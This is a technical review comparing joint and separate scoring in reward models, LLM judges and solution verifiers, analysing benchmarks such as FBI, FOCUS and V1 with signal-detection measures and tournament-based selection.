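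-log P(y_a | x) - log P(y_b | x, y_a)

and the second term trains the model to predict one response after reading another. Leaving that term out lowered GRAM's RewardBench average by 1.9 points. Practice at relating two responses may therefore help, although dropping the term also gives the model less text to learn from.

(A row in the GRAM paper could mislead anyone comparing these studies. It gives the joint model from *RLHF Workflow* 76.8% on Chat Hard and 97.3% on Reasoning. Those are ArmoRM's scores in Lambert and colleagues' table, so the row is probably mislabelled.)

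### The same method on two base models

Yang and colleagues compared the two formats in models that judge answers about images and videos. Their joint model reads the image or video along with the prompt and all the responses, and a small two-layer network produces the scores. If the scores are r_1 to r_N, the loss is

-log(exp(r_best) / Σ_i exp(r_i))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the best response's share, which is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. If the best of four responses scores 2 and the others score 1, 0 and 0, its share is 61% and the loss is 0.49. Raising the best response's score or lowering any of the others reduces the loss. Yang and colleagues shuffle the responses during training to prevent position bias.

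The single-response model starts from the same base model, reads one response at a time and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. According to the paper, both kinds of model were trained on the same 73,000 examples. In four of the tests, the model chooses between two responses, and in the two MR²Bench tests it picks the best of four.

| Test | Molmo2-4B, single | Molmo2-4B, joint | Qwen3-VL-4B, single | Qwen3-VL-4B, joint |
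| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VL-RewardBench | 57.7% | 62.1% | 67.4% | 63.6% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 61.9% | 73.8% | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench | 64.7% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 84.7% |
| VideoRewardBench | 60.8% | 64.3% | 58.1% | 64.9% |
| MR²Bench-Image | 41.2% | 52.5% | 49.6% | 58.8% |
| MR²Bench-Video | 37.6% | 47.1% | 40.6% | 47.5% |
| Average | 54.0% | 64.8% | 63.0% | 65.1% |

With Molmo2-4B, the joint model scored higher than the single-response model on every test, and its average was 10.8 points higher. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the average gain was only 2.1 points, and the single-response model scored higher on all three tests that compare two answers about images. The single-response Qwen model also averaged about one point higher across the four two-response tests. The joint model's overall lead came from the tests with four responses, where it averaged 53.2% and the single-response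 model averaged 45.1%. The joint model's loss directly trains it to pick the best of several responses, which may have helped on those tests.

The joint models scored almost the same, at 64.8% and 65.1%, while the single-response models were nine points apart. The base model therefore mattered mostly because single-response scoring worked poorly with Molmo2. Before any reward training, Yang and colleagues had prompted both base models to judge responses in pairs, and Molmo2 averaged 59.7% and Qwen 63.5%. After single-response training, Molmo2 scored lower than it had when prompted, and Qwen scored about the same.

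Yang and colleagues suggest that the benefit of attention between responses depends on the base model's capabilities. Seeing the other response might help a weaker model identify what matters, whereas a stronger model could already judge each response well separately. But the single-response Molmo2 model may also have trained badly. They chose the scoring network and other design details by testing variants of the joint model on these same six tests, then used the same setup for the single-response model. Choosing settings specifically for the single-response model might have narrowed the gap.

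Those variants also show how much the scores vary for reasons unrelated to joint reading. Changing only the activation function, a simple mathematical step inside the scoring network, moved the joint Molmo2 model's average between 60.5% and 64.8%. On MR²Bench-Image, which has 240 questions, one such change lowered its score from 52.5% to 42.5%. The joint Qwen model's leads, 2.1 points on average and 9.2 points on MR²Bench-Image, are both smaller than these differences.

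The Qwen models may not have had equal data either. On five of the six tests, the joint model's scores match those of Yang and colleagues' main Qwen model, which trained on all 436,000 examples. If the two are the same model, and the single-response model trained on only 73,000 examples, the joint model had six times as much data and still scored lower on three tests.

Yang and colleagues also used the two Molmo2 reward models to train a chatbot. Its win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended answers about images, rose by 5.6 points with the joint model. It rose by 1.2 points with the single-response model in the best of four attempts, and in another, the chatbot learned to answer everything with exclamation marks. This supports joint reading as a training signal for Molmo2, but the comparison uses the base model on which single-response scoring had already done badly.

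Their design also avoids the extra computation that joint reading usually requires. The model scores every response in one run, so it handles four responses to a video up to 3.9 times as fast as separate scoring, which processes the video again for each response.

### A joint head without attention between the inputs

In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) kept more factors constant than any of the text studies did. Their system generates videos of rare driving scenes, such as a car spinning in place. They needed a reward model to judge how realistic the vehicles look. To make training pairs, they generated the same scene with less and less guidance, which makes the vehicles look worse. Each pair shows the same vehicle in the same frame, so the images should differ only in quality.

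An existing vision model called DINOv3 turns each image into a vector. Zhang and colleagues froze its weights, so the scalar and joint models received identical vectors, z_1 and z_2, and trained only the small networks on top. The scalar network gives each image a score between 0 and 1 and learns from the Bradley-Terry loss. The joint network h takes both vectors, in both orders:

P(first is better) = σ((h(z_1, z_2) - h(z_2, z_1)) / 2)

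This formula has an order swap built in, so reversing the order of the images always reverses the verdict. The joint model reached 95% accuracy on the test set, and the scalar model reached 91%.

DINOv3 processes each image separately, so the model's four-point gain can't come from attention between the two images. Zhang and colleagues credit the gain to contrasting the images "within a shared forward pass", but the model works like a bi-encoder with a trained network to compare the vectors.

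Some algebra shows where the gain could come from. Suppose h were linear, so that h(z_1, z_2) = u · z_1 + v · z_2 for two lists of weights, u and v. Then

(h(z_1, z_2) - h(z_2, z_1)) / 2 = ½(u - v) · z_1 - ½(u - v) · z_2

which is one image's score minus the other's, exactly as in a scalar model. Any advantage from combining the vectors must therefore come from the network's nonlinear layers. They can make the importance of a feature in one image depend on the other image.

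The scalar model was also at a disadvantage because its scores lie between 0 and 1. The highest probability it can assign to either response is therefore σ(1), or 73%, and its loss can never fall below 0.31. It can still rank every pair correctly, but even the easiest pairs keep a substantial loss during training. A scalar model with unrestricted scores would have been a fairer baseline.

### LLM-Blender and its independent rivals

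The rankers that Jiang and colleagues compared in 2023 differ in more ways. They tested PairRanker, the original version of PairRM, against three methods that score candidates one at a time:

- MLM-Scoring measures how predictable a candidate's words are to a language model, with no training on which candidates are better.
- SimCLS is a bi-encoder. It scores a candidate by the similarity between its vector and the prompt's.
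- SummaReranker reads the prompt together with one candidate, as a scalar reward model does, and learns to separate the best candidate from the others.

PairRanker's rankings agreed best with ChatGPT's. The relevant comparison is with SummaReranker, but the two methods are trained with different losses. PairRanker also runs 110 times to compare every pair of eleven candidates in both orders, while SummaReranker runs eleven times. As with duoBERT, some of the gain could come from averaging over many judgements.

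The reference rankings may also favour joint reading, because ChatGPT produced them by comparing candidates in pairs. If those comparisons tend to reflect features that stand out only side by side, a ranker that also reads candidates in pairs is more likely to match ChatGPT's rankings, whether or not those features matter.

The complete LLM-Blender system had an average rank of 3.2, where 1 is best, compared with 3.9 for the best single language model. But it also uses a second model to merge the three highest-ranked answers, so this result doesn't measure the benefit of joint reading.

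### Few of these tests isolate small differences

For text, joint reading improves accuracy most consistently on Reasoning, with gains of 8.3 points in *RLHF Workflow* and 5.0 and 10.0 points in the two GRAM comparisons. Gains on Chat Hard are less consistent, at 0.7, 5.8 and 7.2 points. Training data can matter more than the format, since the scalar model from *RLHF Workflow* scored 86.4% on Reasoning and GRAM's 8B joint baseline scored only 72.4%. Both models have eight billion parameters, though their base models differ slightly.

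None of these averages measures how well a model judges two nearly identical texts. The pairs of driving images come closest to differing only in quality, but their flaws can spread across the whole vehicle, so the model doesn't have to find one decisive detail. The other image and video tests mostly use answers from different models, which can differ in many ways.

RewardBench's 984 code pairs are the best data in these studies for such a test. Dong and colleagues released both of their models, so comparing them on those pairs alone would show whether the joint model is better at choosing between a program and its buggy version. A gain there wouldn't show whether joint reading helps in the Suez case, because a program often contains evidence of its own bug, unlike a response with an isolated wrong date.

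## Tests with planted errors

Planted errors are mistakes that researchers insert into good responses. The original and the altered version form a pair much like the two Suez answers. The same evaluator can score the two versions separately and compare them directly, so the only thing that changes is whether it reads them together. Two large tests did this and got different results.

### Errors in written answers

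Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) built a test set called FBI for *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. They had GPT-4-Turbo answer 500 prompts and then write altered versions of its answers, which students checked by hand. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 contain errors in 22 categories, such as a changed number, a swapped name or a wrong formula. The other 516 contain harmless changes, mostly paraphrases, that shouldn't lower an answer's score.

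GPT-4-Turbo then judged the answers in three ways. In single-answer scoring, it scored the original and the altered answer separately, and the error counted as missed if the score stayed the same. In pairwise comparison, it compared the two answers in both orders, and the error counted as missed unless it picked the original both times. In reference-guided scoring, it scored the altered answer next to the original, which the prompt labelled as a reference answer, and the error counted as missed if the altered answer got full marks.

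The table shows the share of errors it missed, using the prompt that worked best overall for each method.

| Task | Errors | Separate scores | Joint comparison | Marked reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | 483 | 54% | 42% | 11% |
| Long-form writing | 528 | 57% | 64% | 26% |
| Following instructions | 379 | 57% | 61% | 49% |
| Reasoning | 494 | 25% | 32% | 4% |

Joint comparison beat separate scoring only on factual errors. One factual category changes numbers (1987 to 1887, for example), almost exactly as in the Suez case. GPT-4-Turbo missed 59% of these errors with separate scores and 40% with joint comparison. In 72 joint comparisons, it never preferred the wrong number in both orders. Its misses were 8 ties and 21 verdicts that changed with the order of the responses.

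Counting every tie as a miss exaggerates the gain from joint comparison, as it did in *PersEvalBench*. If ties and order-dependent verdicts get half credit, the average score for a coin flip, the gain falls from 12 points to 6. Accuracy on all the factual errors is then about 79% for joint comparison and 73% for separate scores.

Joint comparison didn't help GPT-4-Turbo detect missing facts, even though the other answer contained them. The model missed 65% of these omissions with a plain comparison prompt and 64% when it scored each answer separately. It missed 87% with the comparison prompt used in the table, probably because that prompt told it to look for invented content.

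The result for instructions depends heavily on one category, in which the altered answer makes unwarranted assumptions about the request. GPT-4-Turbo preferred the altered answer in both orders for 65 of these 81 pairs. It evidently detected a difference, but its preference was the opposite of the annotators'. Without that category, joint comparison would miss 51% of the instruction errors and separate scoring would miss 50%.

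### Errors in answers about images

Two of the same researchers later ran a similar test on newer models. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) built FOCUS, a set of over 4,000 altered outputs for testing vision-language models, which read both images and text. Some are written answers about an image, with changes such as "strawberries" becoming "raspberries". The rest are generated images that no longer match their prompt. As in FBI, the set includes harmless changes, and people checked every alteration.

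These results are for written answers with the plainest prompt. "Called equal" means the two separate scores were the same or the joint verdict was a tie.

| Evaluator | Errors missed, separate | Errors missed, joint | Harmless changes called equal, separate | Harmless changes called equal, joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3% | 13.1% | 43.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 15.7% | 47.8% | 18.3% |
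| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 22.8% | 43.1% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6% | 14.3% | 50.0% | 14.0% |

All four models missed far fewer errors when they compared the answers jointly. The same was true of generated images, though Gemini improved less with the plain prompt, where its misses fell from 46.2% to 31.5%.

The models are two years newer than GPT-4-Turbo, which may explain why the gains are much larger than in FBI. The task also suits joint reading unusually well. Once a model notices that one answer mentions strawberries and the other raspberries, it can look at the image to see which is right. The Suez pair has no image to check. Khan and colleagues found that joint comparison helped a lot with errors about visible details, which fits this explanation.

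### Better judgement or more winners?

The last two columns of the table show that when the change was harmless, Gemini rated the two answers equal only 14.6% of the time in joint comparison, against 43.4% with separate scores. So it named winners more often whether or not there was an error, which is a reason for caution because that alone would reduce its misses.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates the ability to tell two situations apart from the readiness to report a difference. Call it a hit when the evaluator marks an altered answer down for a real error, and a false alarm when it marks one down for a harmless change. The usual measure of discrimination is

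d′ = z(hit rate) - z(false-alarm rate)

where z is the inverse of Φ, the normal probability function used earlier. An evaluator with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a d′ of about 1. So does one with 84% hits and 50% false alarms. The second evaluator misses only half as many errors, but it is no better at telling errors from harmless changes.

Counting only misses can therefore make guessing look good. A judge that flips a coin for each pair has a d′ of zero, yet it misses only 50% of the errors, a smaller share than GPT-4-Turbo missed on facts when it scored responses separately. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge that always answers "A" does equally well if each pair appears in both orders. Under FBI's stricter rule, which requires a judge to pick the original in both orders, the judge that always answers "A" never succeeds, and the coin flipper succeeds only a quarter of the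 time.

The way FOCUS counts detections also favours separate scoring. Any change in a separate score counts, even if the score went up after the error, while a joint comparison has to pick the right answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which shares part of its title with Zheng and colleagues' paper, shows how much the direction of the change can matter. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately judged the two responses in each of 493 pairs, one written to satisfy a requirement and one to violate it. Its verdicts differed in 274 pairs, but in 88 of those it approved the violation and rejected the good response.

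But FOCUS counts tied scores as misses, and its five-point scale makes ties likely. These two differences bias the comparison in opposite directions, and their net effect is unclear.

### Applying signal detection to FOCUS

Calculating d′ for joint comparison requires knowing how often the evaluator preferred the original to a harmless variant. The published rates combine wins for the original with wins for the variant, but d′ can still be calculated under two extreme assumptions.

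Gemini picked the original in 86.9% of the pairs where the change was an error, and named a winner in 85.4% of the pairs where the change was harmless. If the original won half of the harmless pairs that had a winner, Gemini picked it in only 42.7% of all harmless pairs, which would mean Gemini was good at telling errors from harmless changes. If the original won all of them, Gemini picked it in 85.4% of harmless pairs, and the presence of an error made almost no difference.

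The table gives d′ for all four models under both assumptions, treating changes in separate scores the same way. The table also counts every score that changed after an error as a decrease, which favors separate scoring.

| Evaluator | Even split, separate | Even split, joint | Original always favoured, separate | Original always favoured, joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.03 | 1.31 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
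| GPT-5.4 | 0.79 | 1.24 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.04 | -0.39 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.24 | -0.01 |

With an even split, joint comparison improves discrimination for every model. If the original always won, joint comparison would be no better for any model and worse for three.

Joint comparison probably did improve discrimination in FOCUS, though by less than the fall in misses suggests. Some preference for the original is likely, because editing can make a text clumsier or slightly damage an image. But the original can't plausibly have won every time, because the negative value for Claude would then mean that it rejected harmless changes more often than real errors.

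Rerunning the harmless pairs would help settle this. An evaluator that picks winners arbitrarily should change its verdicts between runs, while one biased against edited text should keep choosing the original. Some instability is normal on close pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* randomized the order across 50 runs and found that an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common one.

The prompt can affect how readily an evaluator changes its scores, even when it reads one answer at a time. In FOCUS, GPT-5.4 missed 44.1% of errors when it gave one overall score and 28.2% when it scored several qualities separately. But with separate scores, its ratings changed after 71.6% of harmless edits, almost the same as the 71.8% for errors, so it had become more sensitive to changes of any kind.

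Comparison prompts also influence how readily a judge names a winner. The joint-judging prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* forbids ties unless the responses are "truly indistinguishable". This instruction makes sense for the Suez pair, but a paraphrase is also distinguishable from the original, so a judge that follows the prompt literally has to prefer one even if both are equally good.

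FBI gives a clearer result because the two modes had almost the same false-alarm rate. With the prompts used in the first table, GPT-4-Turbo treated 71% of the harmless changes as equal when scoring responses separately and 72% when comparing them. Being more willing to name a winner therefore can't easily explain why it caught more factual errors when comparing. But the harmless changes come from all four tasks, so the false-alarm rate for facts alone could be different.

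This doesn't hold for every prompt. When the prompt told GPT-4-Turbo to judge only one aspect of the answer, joint comparison reduced the share of factual errors it missed from 74% to 44%, a much larger gain. But the share of harmless changes it treated as equal also fell, from 96% to 71%. When the prompt didn't ask for an explanation, joint comparison did better on both measures. The share of factual errors missed fell from 67% to 52%, and the share of harmless changes treated as equal rose from 83% to 93%. This result is the best evidence in either test that joint reading can improve the detection of factual errors.

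A finer scale might give separate scoring some of the same benefit. Doddapaneni and colleagues widened two of their scales from three grades to five and found a slight improvement. They didn't try averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* did.

### Telling the evaluator which answer is right

Joint comparison and reference-guided scoring both show the evaluator the good answer, but only reference-guided scoring labels it as good. The difference in the evaluator's performance between the two therefore roughly indicates how much of the difficulty lies in deciding which answer is better.

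GPT-4-Turbo missed far fewer errors when the reference answer was labeled. It missed 42% of factual errors when it had to choose between the answers and 11% when it was told which one was the reference. For changed numbers, the misses fell from 40% to 8%. The model could evidently find most of the differences when it had the correct version to check against. In joint comparison, it had the same two texts but often failed to choose the correct one.

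The detection criterion for reference-guided scoring is lenient, because an error counts as detected if the answer loses even one point out of ten. GPT-4-Turbo gave a score of 9 to 108 of the 483 answers with factual errors. Counting those as misses too would raise its miss rate from 11% to 33%, still below the 42% for joint comparison.

A harsh evaluator also does well on this measure. Llama-3-70B-Instruct missed only 1% of the factual errors when it had a reference, but it gave full marks to just 13% of the harmless variants, compared with 63% for GPT-4-Turbo. If any lost mark counts as a detection, d′ is about 1.2 for Llama and 1.6 for GPT-4-Turbo, so GPT-4-Turbo was better at telling errors from harmless changes, although it missed more errors.

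In FOCUS, the label no longer helped much. Gemini missed 15.1% of the errors in written answers with a marked reference, compared with 13.1% in a plain joint comparison. GPT-5.4 and Qwen also did worse with the reference. Only Claude did better, missing 19.9% instead of 22.8%. The label may be less useful here because the evaluator can check the facts against the image. It should matter more for a question like the Suez date, where the evaluator has only its own knowledge.

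Khan and colleagues also replaced the reference with a differently worded correct answer. Gemini's miss rate on written answers rose from 15.1% to 18.8%, and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%. The increases are small, but they fit the idea that a difference is easier to find when the rest of the text matches word for word. Reading two responses together may therefore help less when they express the same claims in different words than when they are nearly identical.

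### Errors that don't affect the score

Evaluators sometimes mention an error in their explanation but leave the score unchanged. Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo read the explanations GPT-4-Turbo gave when it scored answers separately and its scores missed the error. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo found a mistake mentioned in 140 of 904 cases, or about 15%. With the prompt that focused on one aspect of the answer, it found a mistake mentioned for 111 of the 356 missed factual errors. Counting those 111 as detections would lower that prompt's miss rate on factual errors from 74% to 51%.

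The true figure may be somewhat lower, because GPT-3.5-Turbo looked for any reported mistake, not just the planted one. Still, some of the weakness of separate scoring seems to arise after the evaluator has found the error and must decide whether a single mistake deserves a lower grade. A comparison makes that decision easier, since even a tiny flaw is enough to break a tie. In FOCUS, explanations and verdicts also matched more closely in joint comparison than in separate scoring.

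This part of the benefit of joint comparison probably doesn't carry over to scalar reward models, because their scores are already fractional.

### Newer tests on text alone

Few recent tests use planted errors in text and judge them both ways. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, did so with proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each of their 250 pairs contains a valid proof and an invalid one, so there is no doubt about which is better. Joint comparison came out worse for most models:

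| Evaluator | Separate scores | Joint comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.9% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9% | 25.2% |

But the scoring rules again differ. A joint comparison had to be right in both orders, while separate scores only had to put the valid proof ahead once. Random guessing would pass the joint test 25% of the time, almost exactly Gemini 2.5 Flash's result, and would pass the separate test nearly half the time if scores rarely tied. Claude Opus 4.5's average accuracy over the two orders could be anywhere from 59.8% to 79.9%, depending on how many of its failed comparisons were right in one order. So the lower pass rates on the joint test don't show that reading both proofs made the models worse at finding errors.

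Most of the pairs also aren't near-identical. Only 50 of the invalid proofs come from a minimal edit to a valid one, such as using the wrong one of two similar assumptions. The others include long faulty proofs, proofs with misleading comments, and Python code in place of Lean. The overall figures combine all these kinds of pairs.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) comes closer to the Suez case. In its test set, JudgerEva-Standard, GPT-4o inserted one of four kinds of error into one answer from each pair of written answers, and seven judges read every pair in both orders. GPT-4o was one of the judges and ranked sixth overall, so it had no obvious advantage on errors it had written. The study measures only joint judgements. It would be a direct test of whether the second answer helps if the same judges also scored each answer separately, on a fine scale and with ties treated the same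 way.

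## Choosing among sampled solutions

A language model that attempts a problem several times will often write both correct and incorrect solutions. Developers can have a verifier, a model that judges correctness, pick one solution, then check the pick against a known answer or a set of tests. This evaluates the verifier on errors that models make on their own, which planted errors may not resemble.

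In most of these experiments, the model that wrote the solutions also verifies them. If it picked at random, its accuracy would be that of a single attempt, called pass@1. If it always picked a correct solution when there was one, its accuracy would be pass@N, the share of problems that at least one of N attempts solves. The gap between the two is still wide for strong models. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of computer tasks, pass@5 is higher than pass@1 by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Claude Fable 5.1.

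### How V1 picks a solution

Singh and colleagues tested separate and joint verification with closely matched prompts. In the separate prompt, the verifier gets a problem and one solution, and must reason before rating the solution's correctness from 1 to 10. In the joint prompt, it gets two solutions and must rate each on the same scale. Under both prompts, the verifier must trace code on test cases without running it, and grade maths solutions only on the final answer.

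Sixteen solutions make 120 possible pairs, so V1 chooses which ones to compare with a tournament. It first pairs solutions until each has met at least two opponents. It then follows the Swiss system used in chess, which matches players with similar records. A solution's score is its weighted win rate:

score of i = Σ_j w_ij · v_ij / Σ_j w_ij, where w_ij = max(|r_i - r_j| / 9, 0.1)

Here v_ij is 1 if solution i beats solution j, 0.5 if they tie and 0 if i loses, and r_i and r_j are their ratings in that comparison. A solution that wins one comparison 10 to 1 and loses another 6 to 7 scores 0.9, because the loss has a ninth of the win's weight.

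The table gives V1's gain over separate verification, in percentage points, with 16 solutions per problem.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeContests | Code | +7.3 | +6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench-v5 | Code | +8.6 | +4.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | Maths | +10.0 | +6.7 |

HMMT has only 30 problems, so the largest gain amounts to three problems. The code gains are better supported, because CodeContests has 165 problems and LiveCodeBench-v5 has 279. V1 also helped with real software bugs. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight fixes for each of 300 reported issues, and the fixes it picked resolved 33.3% of the issues with joint verification and 28.3% with separate verification.

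### Extra ratings and broken ties

V1 gives the verifier a second solution, but it also collects more ratings. Separate verification rates each of the 16 solutions once. At its largest budget, V1 makes 48 comparisons, and each produces two ratings, so a solution gets six ratings on average.

Singh and colleagues compared the methods at an equal number of model calls. With 64 calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 33% on the code benchmarks with separate verification and 45% with V1. But with separate verification the model wrote 32 solutions and rated each one once, while with V1 it wrote 16 and made 48 comparisons. Writing more solutions makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but it also adds wrong solutions that could get a top rating. The comparison doesn't show how separate verification would do with 16 solutions and three ratings of each.

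Some of the gain also comes from breaking ties. In one coding problem, 15 of the 16 solutions were rated 10 when scored separately, including one that checked the wrong character because of an off-by-one error. The separate method broke the tie by taking the first solution on the list, which was the faulty one, while V1 ranked that solution last. In another problem, 12 solutions tied at 10, and nine of them were wrong.

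Ties also explain much of the gain from comparing responses in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. The judge tied 59.8% of the pairs when it scored the responses separately and 3.9% when it compared them, and its effective accuracy rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. If a tie counts as a coin flip, the pairs it tied when scoring separately account for about 15 of those 20 points.

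On one problem, separate verification gave the only correct solution an 8 and a wrong one a 10, while V1 ranked the correct one first. On another, separate verification gave all 16 solutions a 10, and V1 ranked the only correct one last. Singh and colleagues suggest that comparing solutions that look alike can amplify differences in style.

Training the verifier didn't remove the gap. Singh and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write and verify code, with the same settings except that one rated solutions separately and the other rated them jointly. The joint version picked correct programs 6.5 to 7.3 points more often on three benchmarks. It again had more ratings, though, with two comparisons per solution instead of one separate rating.

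### A fairer test of separate ratings

Buvanesh and colleagues tested separate verification with repeated ratings, which V1 had not done. They sampled 128 solutions per problem from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B. The separate method rated each solution up to three times and averaged the ratings, which also breaks many ties. They compared it with V1 and with their own method, SCORPIO, which repeatedly shuffles the solutions into groups of four and has the verifier rate the solutions in each group together. They compared the methods at equal dollar cost, counting both input and output tokens.

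On HMMT and a set of puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the strongest alternative's. On LiveCodeBench-v6, all three methods were about equally accurate. V1 had beaten single separate ratings on that benchmark, so for code, averaging a few ratings seems to recover most of the gain from joint reading.

They also measured how often a wrong solution scores at least as high as a right one. If this happens with probability p for a given pair, they split it into two parts:

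p = p² + p(1 - p)

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Averaging more ratings helps when the right solution has the higher average rating, but makes a mistake more likely when the wrong one does. Joint rating had lower bias than separate rating on both HMMT and LiveCodeBench-v6, which suggests that reading other solutions helps in a way that repeated ratings can't. However, this measure counts a tie as an error, so a verifier that keeps giving both solutions a 10 looks biased even if it doesn't favor the wrong one.

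The choice of pairs matters less than V1's results suggest. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B scored 76.3% on LiveCodeBench-v6 with the tournament and 72.5% with random pairs, a difference of five problems out of 131. When Buvanesh and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same model and benchmark, random pairing ranked solutions as well as the tournament or better at higher budgets, because its results varied less between runs.

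Larger groups weren't always better either. Groups of eight had higher bias than smaller groups on LiveCodeBench-v6, possibly because it is harder to compare that many programs at once.

### Choosing an agent's next command

In *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), the verifier chooses among actions instead of finished solutions. The experiment uses a terminal agent, a language model that completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. At each step, a fixed model called TMAX-9B proposes eight commands, the verifier picks one, and the agent's software runs it. A bad command can change the computer in ways that make later steps harder.

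Kang and colleagues tested pointwise, pairwise, and listwise verification, with TMAX-9B verifying its own commands. Listwise verification puts all eight commands in one input. For pairwise verification, they used a partial tournament, which needs 22 to 25 calls when all eight commands are different, rather than the 28 needed to compare every pair. They ran each method three times on 98 tasks.

| Verification | Verifier calls per step | Successful runs | Tokens written by the verifier per run |
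| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (one command proposed) | 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Listwise | 1 | 51.0% | 600 |
| Pointwise | 8 | 52.4% | 7,000 |
| Pairwise | 22-25 | 54.8% | 125,700 |

Pairwise verification did best, but it beat pointwise by only seven runs out of 294. Its lead over no verification was twice as large, but even that lead has a 95% confidence interval from -0.7 to 10.2 points. Listwise verification, which also reads the commands together, did slightly worse than scoring them separately.

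The pairwise verifier wrote about 18 times as much as the pointwise one, partly because its prompt asks for a longer explanation. The extra writing may not have helped, since the pairwise verifier's success rate rose to 56.1% when Kang and colleagues had it output only a letter. Extra calls don't always help either. In a version they trained on a stronger model's comparisons, asking for five verdicts per pair instead of one lowered success from 57.1% to 53.4%.

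The verifier's quality mattered much more than the format. With GPT-5.6 Sol as a listwise verifier, one call per step and the same source of commands, 68.0% of runs succeeded. TMAX-9B had been proposing useful commands but not selecting them. Individual commands have no correct labels, so these results measure verification only through the success of whole runs.

### Disagreement as a sign of error

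If two solutions to a maths problem give different answers, at least one is wrong, and a verifier can start with the step where the solutions diverge. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, argue that this matters because language models often overlook mistakes but handle them better when told where to look.

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem and checked each solution separately, up to 50 times. When the top three had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs, with instructions to find each point where the two solutions diverged and decide which was right. It made each comparison 100 times, and the solution with the most wins was selected.

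| Benchmark | Problems | Most common answer | Separate checks | With comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 500 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME 2024 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

The comparisons helped on every benchmark, though each figure comes from a single run. They also required up to 300 more calls for three solutions that had already received 150 in total. On MATH, the top three solutions passed nearly 90% of their separate checks on average. With 50 checks, a pass rate of 90% has a standard error of about 4 points, so nearly equal scores could hide a real difference. More separate checks might also have broken some of these ties.

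Zhao and colleagues ran a more direct test on difficult pairs of solutions from these experiments, one right and one wrong. Other models judged each solution separately as correct or incorrect. The models then read both solutions together, with a suggestion to look for disagreements, and had to choose the correct one.

Comparing separate verdicts with side-by-side choices requires converting the verdicts into accuracy on pairs. Separate verdicts pick the right solution if the model accepts the right one and rejects the wrong one. If it accepts both or rejects both, it has to guess. If a guess counts as half right, the model's accuracy on pairs is the average of its accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones.

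| Model | Accepts right solutions | Rejects wrong solutions | Accuracy on pairs from separate verdicts | Accuracy with joint reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 31.0% | 53.8% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 22.5% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 68.8% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 44.5% | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 56.5% | 66.0% | 80.0% |

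Only one of the five models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, gained from joint reading, and GPT-4o did worse than chance. These models are old, and current ones may make better use of a disagreement. But the result fits the distinction between locating a disagreement and adjudicating it, because even with a hint to look at the disagreements, the other four were no better at deciding which solution was right.

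Buvanesh and colleagues describe a case in which disagreement between solutions helped expose a wrong answer. The task, an HMMT problem, was to find the smallest possible value of xyz, where x, y and z are positive numbers that satisfy three equations. The equations allow two values, 576 and 1/576. Many of GPT-OSS-20B's solutions assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1, which leaves only 576. One such solution averaged 9.95 out of 10 when it was rated 20 times on its own, but 2.60 when it was rated 20 times in random groups of four.

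In the group the paper reproduces, three solutions answered 576 and one answered 1/576. Starting from these two answers, the verifier checked whether the numbers could be less than 1 and found that they could. It then scored the three wrong solutions 1 and the correct one 10, so the correct answer won despite being outnumbered. The fourth solution had given the verifier a possibility to check against the problem.

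### When both solutions share an error

When two solutions make the same mistake, comparing them shows no difference at that point, and their agreement may make the mistake seem more credible. The verifier can then catch it only in the same way it would when reading one solution alone.

Shared errors are common when one model writes all the solutions. In the HMMT example, 67 of the 128 solutions gave 576 and 45 gave the right answer. If the verifier compares a solution that answers 576 with one other chosen at random, there is a 52% chance that the other also answers 576. If it compares that solution with three others, the chance that all three answer 576 is about 14%.

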